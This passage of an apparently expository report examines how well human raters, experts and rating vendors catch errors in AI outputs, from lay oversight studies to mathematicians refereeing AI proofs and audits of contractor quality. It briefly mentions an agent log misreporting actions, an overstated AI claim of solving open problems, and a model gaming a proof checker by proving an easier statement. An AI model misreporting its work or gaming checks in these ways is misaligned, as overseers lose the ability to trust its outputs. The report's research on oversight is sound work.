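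Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI, that this strategy helps explain an influential result. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found the opposite pattern on general-knowledge exam questions. Participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and those who sent none did best. This is consistent with participants answering the questions they knew and deferring on the rest. But hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so we can't conclude that cross-examination was useless. On questions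 about long stories, where participants couldn't know the answer in advance, the number of messages made no significant difference.

They then ran two experiments of their own with questions that most participants couldn't answer unaided. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (the invented language also used in FindTheFlaws). Each question had two options, and they chose the questions so that the model answered exactly 75% of them correctly.

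In the chat experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5, typically for about seven minutes per question. They got 55% right beforehand and 71% afterwards, significantly less than the 75% they would have got by always copying the model's answer. The half who first read the model's arguments for both options scored 73% and the others 69%, but the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

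The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives enough detail to calculate a detection rate. Each participant saw one question that the model had answered wrongly beforehand, and 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model's replies supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, or 21% of all the model's errors, participants reached the right answer by catching contradictions or piecing together what they learned from the model. The other 12 were mostly slips or luck. Given an overall accuracy of 71%, participants must also have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers.

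Participants had much better conditions in the research experiment, for which Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of questions they might look into. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. After well over a thousand hours of research in total, both groups were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer unread.

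Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose after they did the research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants who found nothing that contradicted the model often took this as support for its answer. One leaned towards the model's answer on a legal question because "more often than not, AI is correct".

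That reasoning has some basis, since the participants had been told that the model was usually right, and a search that finds no contradiction should make anyone a little more confident. But the search is weak evidence if the person doesn't know where to look. For the problems GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

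Matching the model's accuracy also doesn't prove that raters provide no check, since accepting every answer scores well when the model is usually right. The chat participants scored worse than if they had accepted every answer, but they rejected wrong answers about twice as often as right ones, so their verdicts contain some information for training.

Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which a method for helping people oversee a frontier model beat showing them the model's own choice of answer. They caution that their results may not carry over to experts or to better methods. One reason to take this caution seriously is that the specialists who audited AI verdicts on research reports became more accurate by doing so, and they knew enough to judge the reasons they were given.

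Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. It found that people and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were the better performers, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As models improve, they will outperform people on more tasks.

### Reviewing the work of a computer-using agent

Checking an AI agent adds another difficulty because the rater may need to know what the agent did as well as what it concluded. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), researchers mostly at Microsoft ran three small user studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. The agent shows the user a plan, a written log of each action and screenshots.

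In the opening study, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised the agent on three everyday tasks at once and could step in at any time. With this supervision, the final result was still wrong in one of nine attempts to add a pizza to an online shopping cart, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items, but the cart contained only two.

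The next study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a display that spelled out what the task required. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart makes a sensible plan easy to see but may leave out the details that would reveal a mistake in carrying it out. Full logs include those details, but participants found them repetitive and hard to get through.

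For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. They report its effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. With the new interface, participants found errors faster (g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely improved (g = 0.18), and they were more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error (g = 0.85).

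The study had only 12 participants, so these numbers are rough and it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. The increase in misplaced confidence is more worrying if it holds up. A developer who judged the interface by speed and user satisfaction would consider it a success, even though raters would still approve nearly as many wrong outputs and would see less reason to ask for a second opinion.

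The studies also show that it can be hard to define a correct answer in advance. Participants sometimes changed their minds about what they wanted while the agent was working, and the researchers adjusted their scoring accordingly. One participant noticed an error but decided it was acceptable. For tasks like these, a researcher may need to record the user's requirements at both the start and the end before deciding whether a verdict was right.

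### How much depends on time, access and help

None of these experiments gave raters the same outputs under different time limits, so the effect of time is hard to isolate. More time would almost certainly have helped with Wen's reading questions, because people without a limit had found the answers in the same passages. It seems to have helped much less with the legal and medical questions. Participants in the research experiment had about three times as long as those in the chat experiment and could also use the web, yet they scored 74%, compared with 71% in the chat experiment. The people, the model and the way they used it also differed. A rater who keeps reading a story will eventually reach the relevant passage, but 20 minutes of searching may not show someone without legal training which exception to a rule applies.

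Access to the right tool can matter more than time. Wen's programmers could run the code but still approved 48% of the trained model's wrong programs, because they tried only the inputs they thought of. With the official tests, they could have caught all of the wrong programs within seconds, since a program counted as wrong only if it failed one of those tests.

Giving raters AI help has a less predictable effect. GPT-4's research suggestions made no measurable difference overall, and in the first group of freelancers, those who received them did slightly worse. But OpenAI's code critic helped reviewers find planted bugs. A critic can point to a particular line for the reviewer to test, whereas a layperson given a list of research questions must still do most of the research.

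A developer therefore can't assume that these false-acceptance rates apply to its own raters, who may be better qualified and have more time and better tools. A more informative experiment would give the same outputs to separate groups of raters, with limits of ten minutes, an hour and a day. If the detection rate keeps rising with time, the developer can get better verdicts by paying raters to spend longer. If it levels off while raters are still missing many errors, they need different expertise or tools, and RLHF will keep rewarding some of those errors until they get them.

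## Expert refereeing of AI-written mathematics

Mathematicians who referee research proofs are about as expert as raters can be, and they can spend hours or days on a single argument. Even so, only a handful of people may know an area well enough to judge a new proof in it. Unlike most fields, mathematics can also provide ground truth that doesn't depend on any referee, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language.

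### What a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which each definition, theorem and proof step has one exact meaning. Its small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. Authors can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Lean tracks these gaps, so anyone can tell whether a proof is complete.

The proofs can be enormous because nobody has to read the steps. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists a proof about fluid flow, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, that OpenAI released in September 2026. In November, the mathematician Alpöge announced that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Lean file reportedly has about 17 million lines, which would take over six months to read at one line per second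 without a break. But the hypothesis itself is short, so a specialist could check much more quickly that it is stated correctly in the file.

Lean leaves that check to people. If a formal statement contains two assumptions that contradict each other, anything follows from them, so Lean would accept a proof of the statement even though the proof establishes nothing. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between the proposition in the Lean file, the theorem in the written paper, and the achievement that the developer advertises. A correct proof can still fall short of what was advertised. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers that were unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database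 of these problems.

For training, Lean can partly replace raters. A developer can reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, even if no rater could follow the argument. But a model that also writes the formal statement could earn the reward by proving an easier theorem than the one intended, so a person still has to write or check the statement.

Much of research mathematics is still hard to express in Lean. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) notes that the libraries of existing results are far from complete, and that translating a research proof can take experts months or years even with AI help. The huge AI-written proofs of late 2026 suggest that this time is falling fast. Still, the lack of a formal proof is little evidence of whether a theorem is true. A formal proof also doesn't show that the original written argument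 was sound, because the translator may have repaired it.

### Refereeing AI proofs of unpublished results

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own research, with the answers encrypted, and gave the public a week to try them. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced the project, acknowledged that human experts would have to assess the attempts.

After consulting experts, OpenAI thought that five of the proofs in its entry were probably correct, and then raised the number to six. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. Sienicki and Sienicki report that OpenAI later reassessed a proof it had considered likely correct, after criticism from experts and the wider community.

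OpenAI's *first proof submissions* describes a "fast sprint" in which people chose the best of several attempts at some problems. Choosing this way also favours convincing mistakes, so approval of the chosen attempt is weaker evidence that it is correct.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled test, in which four AI systems received ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Each system had 24 hours, no human help and up to 12 pages per answer. Thirty mathematicians refereed the resulting 39 solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system wrote them.

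The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the fix. The editors weighed the reports and gave each solution a single verdict. They judged 5 essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. Counting those that needed major revisions, 22 of the 39 solutions (56%) failed.

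Barkallah and colleagues later turned some of these solutions into a test for AI proof-checkers, in which 13 of the 16 proofs are flawed. They first dropped one system's solutions and those on which referees disagreed, so the share of flawed proofs in the test (81%) isn't the error rate of the whole batch. The disputed proofs might have shown more about the limits of refereeing.

Abouzaid and colleagues don't report hours per proof, but their schedule allows a rough estimate. The thirty referees met for two days and produced between 78 and 117 reports, about three or four each. If they worked eight-hour days and did all their reading at the meeting, each report took four to six hours. The referees also had an advantage they wouldn't have with a new result, because a person had already solved every problem. One of the referees for Problem 2 was apparently the mathematician who had set it.

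The editors' summaries describe few disagreements between referees. One referee asked for minor revisions to a solution that another found essentially flawless, and the referees of a second solution debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. Neither dispute was about whether the solution should pass. This much agreement is impressive for such difficult material, but the referees were in the same place and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics, so their verdicts weren't fully independent. The results came out two days after grading ended, which left little time to find mistakes in the accepted proofs.

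The solution the referees debated relied on a fact supposedly established in the literature, but one of its citations covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a long time on the missing step and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They could therefore tell that the proof was incomplete, but not whether its key claim was right.

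AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail and the hardest steps only briefly. In Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. All three referees noticed that the cited paper contains no such theorem. The same model made a subtler error in Problem 5, where it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical phrase that allows some exceptions. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. A rater who checked random lines of such proofs would mostly see careful, correct work.

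By the third round, in October, the best systems made far fewer serious errors. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, a system that coordinates several commercial models, solved nine of ten new problems, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that a solution could pass with minor errors, and that the rounds shouldn't be pooled because the problems and the scoring changed.

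Wrong answers lost points in this round, partly because somebody has to read them. Reading an answer now costs far more than generating one. GPT-6 Astra produced its ten answers for $36, or $3.60 each. Thirty experts spent two days grading up to 50 answers from five systems, or more than one working day of expert time per answer.

### A thousand hours of grading

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) collected many more verdicts on easier mathematics. Five AI models attempted 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral-level coursework, spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 proofs. They averaged about 45 minutes per proof, or a little over 20 minutes per reading if two people read each one.

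Two experts graded each problem whenever possible, and a third settled their disagreements. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The main paper doesn't report how often the first two graders agreed, which would be more informative than the total hours. If the third expert decided 5% of cases, the grades would be fairly reliable, but if it was 40%, many of them would depend on who the third expert was.

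Gonzalez and colleagues treat the experts' final scores as correct, so they can measure how well AI graders match experts but not how often the experts are wrong. GPT-5.2 Pro, which they consider their strongest AI grader, approved 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Llama 4 Maverick approved 75%. The experts may have wrongly failed some of those proofs, but that is unlikely to explain such high rates. Many proofs in analysis had a sensible structure but one or two subtle, fatal gaps.

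Whether a proof appears to have a gap can depend on the reader's field. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested an AI checker on 21 First Proof solutions that experts had already judged. The checker rejected all ten invalid proofs but couldn't verify three of the eleven valid ones. One of those three relied on a convention among specialists that the groups they study are "linear", meaning that they can be represented with matrices. The checker did not apply this convention. A careful mathematician from another field could likewise reasonably reject a proof that is complete for specialists. Reports of a verifiable fraction for mathematics therefore have to specify the raters' subfield.

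### Checking OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal model produced the arguments, people wrote them up with AI help, and the model then translated the results into Lean. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, OpenAI's files list no "sorry" gaps in the main formal results. On 2 August, SiliconANGLE noted that none of the results had been peer reviewed and that mathematicians still had to confirm what each formal statement meant.

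Sienicki and Sienicki gathered 18 assessments of individual chapters by late August. None reports a serious error in a main result that further checking confirmed. They acknowledge that the audit isn't independent, because they organised the project, contributed to the assessments and used AI to help write the article. The 18 assessments also don't represent 18 separate reviewers.

Reviewers reconstructed parts of some proofs. For the first chapter, one reviewer recalculated the central constant and got the same value, but nobody rederived all of the estimates behind it. The three chapters with only one assessment each had even less human checking. Where nobody has worked through a step, the main evidence for it is the Lean proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on how confident one is that the formal statement is the right one.

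Later research gave some of the results further support. Song gave a proof of a stronger version of OpenAI's theorem about how hard it is to find the nearest point in a grid-like structure called a lattice. If Song's proof is correct and uses the same definitions, OpenAI's theorem follows from it. Zhou, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, separately disproved a conjecture that OpenAI had also disproved. The use of an OpenAI model makes this evidence less independent. Zhou found only one pair of counterexamples, so OpenAI's claim of an infinite family still depends on its own proof.

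The review of Chapter 8, on a conjecture about the volume of certain geometric shapes, remained unresolved. One reviewer asked for minor revisions and another for major ones because several steps were too compressed to check, though neither found an error. If the statement proved in Lean matches the theorem, the theorem is true even if the written proof has gaps. A specialist with only the written paper therefore couldn't confirm the result, but one who could run Lean and understand the formal statement might.

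The auditors also wrongly objected that a proof in Chapter 6 used the probability of success where it needed the probability of failure. A bar over a symbol marked failure, and the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped it. The objection didn't apply to the formula OpenAI had written, so the auditors withdrew it. In RLHF, a rater working from the same garbled text would have penalised a correct proof.

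### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports the company's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

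Refereeing all of them would take roughly 6,000 to 13,000 hours, assuming two or three referees per manuscript and four to six hours per report, as estimated for First Proof's second batch. That is about three to seven years of full-time work for one person, and no one person knows all the fields involved. Manuscripts longer than First Proof's 12-page limit would take longer.

Lean could greatly reduce the work of refereeing, since experts could compare the formal statements with the written theorems and let the computer check the proofs. The most useful figure would be the number of manuscripts for which a specialist has made this comparison. A count of Lean files alone would include any that prove something other than what the manuscript claims.

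Even a large Lean file doesn't always establish that a proof is correct. In November, Alpöge posted another proof about fluid flow, written with heavy AI assistance and accompanied by about 600,000 lines of Lean. Part of the argument relies on numerical calculations that he hadn't released, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that nobody had independently checked the proof.

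### Fields without a formal checker

Most of what people ask frontier models to write has no equivalent of Lean. Software tests come closest, but they try only some of the inputs a program might receive. For a legal argument or a treatment plan, a developer deciding whether to reward or penalise the output often has nothing better than an expert's opinion. If experts couldn't follow a crucial part of a treatment plan, as happened with Chapter 8, no program could tell them whether the plan was right.

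The First Proof referees also worked under unusually good conditions. The answers were short, the problems had definite solutions that someone already knew, and specialists had hours for each report. Raters judging a long market forecast would usually have none of these advantages, so they would probably agree less often, and their agreement would probably be weaker evidence that they were right.

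Other fields are easier to check than mathematics in some respects, though. One bad step can ruin a proof, but people can still test the conclusion of a flawed analysis. For example, engineers can load a bridge component until it breaks without following the model's reasoning about why it should hold. This works best when the test is quick and safe, so it helps much less with a 20-year policy.

Researchers could also use mathematics to measure how often top experts approve something false. They could mix AI-written proofs of statements that have been proved in Lean with convincing proofs of statements that have been disproved in Lean, then ask specialists to referee them without the formal results. First Proof and QEDBench can't provide this false-acceptance rate because they treat the experts' verdicts as the truth. The rate wouldn't transfer directly to medicine or law. But if specialists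 with several hours per proof often accepted proofs of false statements, developers would have good reason to doubt expert approval in fields that have no formal checker like Lean.

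## Audits of the companies that supply raters

In First Proof, specialist mathematicians refereed solutions to a small set of problems. But developers buy many of the ratings they train on from vendors, which recruit, test and pay raters, assign them tasks and check the results. A developer may never deal directly with the people who judge its model's outputs, so it needs another way to find out how good their judgments are.

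### How ratings reach a developer

Mercor, a vendor whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Applicants talk to an AI interviewer, and those hired must install time-tracking software. Mercor says it accepts only 1–2% of applicants, but bianet's *Humans in the machine* found people with PhDs and long experience of AI work who didn't understand why Mercor had rejected them. A low acceptance rate doesn't show that the interview selects good raters.

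A contractor who goes by the name Katya has described working for Mercor. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* credits her story to The Verge and New York Magazine, and 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) is a longer account in Chinese. On her first project, several hundred people wrote sample chatbot requests, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for a good answer. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". The project stopped two days after she joined. Mercor then offered her a job scoring a chatbot's conversations with real users, and the training call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

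Vendors check finished work more thoroughly when it commands a higher price. Scale AI, another large vendor, says that two experts independently solve each of its PhD-level problems and discuss any differences, and then a final reviewer checks the result. Few developers would pay three experts to judge an everyday chatbot reply.

### Less time and less expertise than in experiments

Experimenters choose their raters carefully. Wen and colleagues dropped careless people after a trial round, and the DeepFact specialists had each published in the area they checked. If production raters have less time or know less about the subject, these studies overstate how many errors production raters catch.

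The contractors who rated answers for Google's Bard chatbot in 2023 seem to have had little time or relevant expertise for checking them. *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) draws on leaked instructions and the testimony of six contract workers. The deadline for auditing an answer could be as short as three minutes. An adult reading 250 words a minute would need all of that time to read a 750-word answer, leaving none to check it. Workers said they had judged answers about medication doses and state laws without any expertise in either.

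Under the leaked guidelines, raters had to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search". One example answer, about Michael Jackson, gave the wrong release year for a film. This mistake counted as minor under the guidelines, so a rater who scored the answer well was following them correctly. Anyone who trained a model on such scores as measures of accuracy would treat the guidelines' tolerance for small errors as the raters' judgment.

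Google replied that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, which is a fair point. It also said that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and that it has other ways to improve accuracy. The effect may not be direct, but raters' mistakes can still reach the model through a reward model or an evaluation score.

Vendors have since recruited many more professionals, but raters still work under time pressure. A communications specialist whom bianet calls Victoria rated outputs for a leading AI laboratory. She said the client sharply cut the time allowed per task and contractors lost their pay for any task that ran over. This is one anonymous worker's account, and it doesn't include the actual time limits. A contractor in her position has a financial reason to stop checking when the time runs out, even if an error seems likely.

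Hiring experts also doesn't guarantee that they do the rating. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a critical commentary on casilli.fr, cites an investigation in which Africa Uncensored journalists reported that Scale AI had left thousands of highly qualified recruits idle for months while people on minimal wages did the work.

Production raters aren't always at a disadvantage compared with participants in experiments. The OpenAI contractors who took about 50 minutes to review each piece of code came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. A vendor can also watch someone make thousands of judgments, so it is much more likely to identify good raters than an experimenter who has only an afternoon.

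### What an audit can measure

The most direct way to check raters is to put items with known answers in their queues. But each rater sees only a few of these items, so it is hard to tell good raters from mediocre ones. A vendor that dismisses anyone who gets fewer than 16 of 20 hidden items right will wrongly dismiss about 4% of raters who are 90% accurate, and keep about 24% of those who are 70% accurate. Hidden items also have to stay secret. In 2025, Business Insider found Scale AI's project files for Meta, Google and xAI in public Google Docs, some of which anyone could edit (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). Raters could look up any test items kept in files like those.

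A vendor can also give a rater the same item twice, some weeks apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges an item carefully with some probability $\eta$ and otherwise tosses a coin. If careful verdicts never change, the rater gives the same verdict twice with probability

$$\eta^2 + \frac{1-\eta^2}{2} = \frac{1+\eta^2}{2}.$$

A rater who repeats 82% of verdicts is therefore careful about 80% of the time. This check needs no ground truth, so it works even for matters of taste. It can't detect a rater who makes the same mistake both times.

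Having specialists re-rate a sample of ordinary work comes closest to measuring accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe expert checks as the industry's usual method, but say they work poorly for preferences because a rater can disagree with the expert without being wrong. On factual questions, the difficulty is cost. The specialists also need to work without seeing the original verdicts, since they may defer to them.

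Identity and credential checks establish who did the rating but not how well they did it. Time records can show that a rater spent too little time to check a ten-page report properly, such as twenty seconds, but they can't show that a rater who spent an hour did check it. More intrusive monitoring would reveal more but can harm the raters. Mercor faced several class-action lawsuits in April 2026 after a security breach exposed screenshots of workers' computers, bianet reports. In the same month, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included invasive screen monitoring. Surge AI, a third vendor, faces claims over unpaid wages and workers' employment status. None of the reported claims against the three companies concerns the accuracy of ratings.

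### Spam in an expert programme

In 2025, Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that was supposed to use subject experts to train Google's AI systems. Landymore summarises them in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated reasoning. Memos called for blocking or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan. Supervisors were advised to screen entries with ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect AI-written text.

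The rest of the account is worker testimony. A former contributor said many people lacked the advanced degrees the work often required. A former queue manager, who reviewed contributors' work, said nobody verified degrees and there weren't enough people to track down spammers. The manager also recalled another team assigning 800 spammers to the queue at once.

Scale AI disputed the story and said the documents showed that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be partly right, because a vendor can receive a lot of spam and still deliver clean data if its filters work. The queue manager's testimony makes that less likely, but it concerns incoming work rather than the data Google received. Only a check of the delivered data could settle the question, and Landymore's article doesn't mention one.

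### Who is behind an account

Outlier, which Scale AI owns, pays contractors based on typical wages in their country, so a verified account from a rich country is worth money to someone in a poorer one. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as buyers, sellers and account owners. A man with a Kenyan phone number tried to open an Outlier account in the name of a Spanish resident, using a service that made his connection appear to come from a home in Spain. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. Another trader took 100 dollars for an account and never delivered it.

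Other people offered to do the rating work for a share of the pay. One said he kept half the earnings from a Canadian account, and another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them when necessary.

The investigation is good evidence that people trade in accounts, but it doesn't show how many ratings come from traded accounts, and the traders had reason to exaggerate. Someone working on a borrowed account may be a good rater, but the developer's records would still be wrong about that person's qualifications. The records could also overstate how many people judged an output, because a team with dozens of accounts might rate the same output several times, and the developer would then count one person's opinion as several independent verdicts.

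### Raters who ask an AI

Mercor's time-tracking software is partly meant to stop contractors from using AI to critique the AI. A company spokeswoman told Mint that some had been caught doing so, but she didn't say how many. The published measurements of AI use come from crowd workers on other tasks.

| Date | Platform and task | Estimated share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summarising medical abstracts | 33–46% |
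| July 2023 | Prolific, the same task | 33–35% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific, a survey about drones and privacy | under 10% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk, the same survey | over 80% |

The first row comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, in which Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) trained a classifier on summaries written by ChatGPT and by people before ChatGPT existed, then applied it to 46 new summaries. As a check, they recorded keystrokes, and the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. The second row comes from a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, in which Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that asking workers directly not to use AI and showing the text as an image cut its use from 28% to 16%. Only 11 of the 31 workers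 caught by the strictest signs of AI use admitted to it.

The 2025 figures come from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which relied mainly on copying and pasting to identify AI use. The study had about 50 people per survey condition and no ground truth. Every participant had an approval rate above 98% on their platform, so a good record did little to screen out AI users on Mechanical Turk. The figures differ so much between platforms that a single industry-wide figure would mean little.

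All of these people were writing text, which leaves traces that a rating doesn't. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on it has pasted nothing into the form. Even with text, researchers can easily miss AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. The most experienced noticed them more often, which suggests that some of the others had missed them. (Nine of the 155 people who took the survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.)

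Using AI can make an individual rater more accurate. Among the Prolific summaries, those classified as AI-written kept more of the abstract's key terms than the human ones did, but they were also much more alike. For a developer that pools several ratings, this similarity can matter more than the accuracy. Suppose a rater working alone is right 75% of the time and a chatbot 85%. The majority verdict of five independent raters will be right about 90% of the time. If all five copy the chatbot's verdict, each rater becomes more accurate, but the majority verdict will be right only 85% of the time.

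Hidden test items may not reveal which raters are copying answers from a chatbot. Xu and Malkin note that language models can pass typical attention checks, perhaps more reliably than people. A rater who copies a chatbot will also pass any test item that the chatbot can answer, so the vendor will unknowingly measure the chatbot's accuracy instead of the rater's.

### The closest figures to an error rate

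None of these leaks, news reports and company statements gives the share of production ratings that are wrong. The closest figure, from Scale AI, is for expert-written answers rather than ratings. Scale AI says that final reviewers flagged 9% of items in its PhD-level pipeline, and that this fell to 1% after it added a check in which two AI models debate each answer and a third judges.

The 9% isn't an error rate either, because reviewers miss some errors and flag some correct answers. The correction formula for planted errors gives an error rate of about 12% if reviewers catch 60% of wrong answers and flag 2% of correct ones, and about 5% if they catch 90% of wrong answers and flag 5% of correct ones.

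The same problem affects Scale AI's test of the AI check. The models caught 82% of the wrong answers in a private set of over 500 problems, compared with 23% for a single model. But final reviewers had decided which answers counted as wrong, so any error they missed would count as a correct answer. Catching more errors also raised the rate of false alarms, by an average of 29 percentage points across the tests.

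Studies of preference data often report a higher number. Liu and colleagues cite several papers as evidence that noise exceeds 20% in many datasets. But this "noise" can include differences of taste, so the figure isn't an error rate.

### Random and shared error

Developers don't have to train on everything a vendor sends. They can drop unreliable raters, collect several verdicts on the same output and, as Google said, use other methods to improve accuracy. If the remaining mistakes are random, they mostly mean that developers have to pay for more ratings. For example, if 30% of ratings are random, the other 70% still favour the better answer, and collecting about twice as many ratings makes up for the lost precision (1/0.7² ≈ 2). On this view, even the Bulba spam might have done little harm to a model, if the spam was meaningless enough.

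Careless raters are usually biased rather than random. Someone in a hurry, for example, may pick the longer or more confident answer. Suppose answer A is right, answer B is wrong but longer, and careful raters choose A 65% of the time. If 30% of ratings are made at random and the rest are careful, A still wins 60.5% of the comparisons. If that 30% comes from people who always pick the longer answer, A wins only 45.5%, and the reward model learns to prefer B.

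Some evidence suggests that real raters' inconsistency isn't random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Random inconsistency would also reverse some close votes, but it wouldn't lean consistently. These were judgments about values, so the result doesn't show how often raters share mistakes about facts.

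Filtering works well on gibberish and on raters who contradict themselves, but badly on mistakes that most raters share. OpenAI found real errors in ChatGPT answers rated "flawless", which shows that some mistakes reach the training data. Three-minute deadlines, guidelines that excuse small errors and reliance on the same chatbot all push many raters towards the same mistakes, which makes shared mistakes a bigger threat to RLHF than spam.

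### What a developer could publish

A developer could report on the quality of its ratings without revealing any prompts, answers or names. For each broad kind of task, such as code or medical questions, it could give:

- the detection rate and false-alarm rate on hidden test items, with the number of items;
- how often specialists who hadn't seen the original verdict disagreed with it on a random sample of delivered work;
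- the median time per rating, and the share of ratings discarded before training;
- how often two raters were both wrong about the same item.

The last figure would show how much averaging raters' judgments can help. If each rater is wrong on 20% of test items and their mistakes are independent, two raters will both be wrong on 4%. If both are actually wrong on 12%, most of their mistakes are shared.

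The developer or an outside auditor should write the hidden items and draw the random sample, because a vendor that loses business over bad results has a reason to choose easy items and outputs. The published rates would still cover only outputs that someone involved in the audit could judge. A developer could also publish the number of sampled outputs its specialists could not judge, which would give outsiders a rough idea of how much of the work nobody in the audit could verify.

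## Whether the verifiable fraction is shrinking

If a developer published those figures, they would describe one group of raters judging one set of outputs at one date. People who worry about RLHF mostly worry that the verifiable fraction will fall as models improve. Testing that requires repeating the measurement on successive models while keeping everything else as constant as possible.

### What would count as a trend

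A convincing series would have to meet four conditions:

- the same protocol each time, including the instructions, the time limit and the tools;
- comparable raters;
- fresh outputs from successive frontier models;
- ground truth that doesn't depend on the raters.

None of the best-known human evaluations measures a trend in the verifiable fraction. In GDPval and First Proof, experts graded work by several AI systems, but there was no independent ground truth to score the graders against. The specialists in DeepFact checked reports with known errors, but the reports came from one generation of systems. Wen and colleagues came closest by comparing answers from before and after training, but those answers came from versions of the same small models.

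Existing contests could supply much of what is missing. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said on its podcast that two judges at the International Mathematical Olympiad mark each school student's proof against a detailed rubric and then defend their marks in discussion. Google submitted its model's solutions anonymously to the same process. The contest has used this judging procedure for decades, with new problems every year. If the organisers added some convincing false proofs each year without telling the judges, they could measure how often judges accept one and whether that rate changes.

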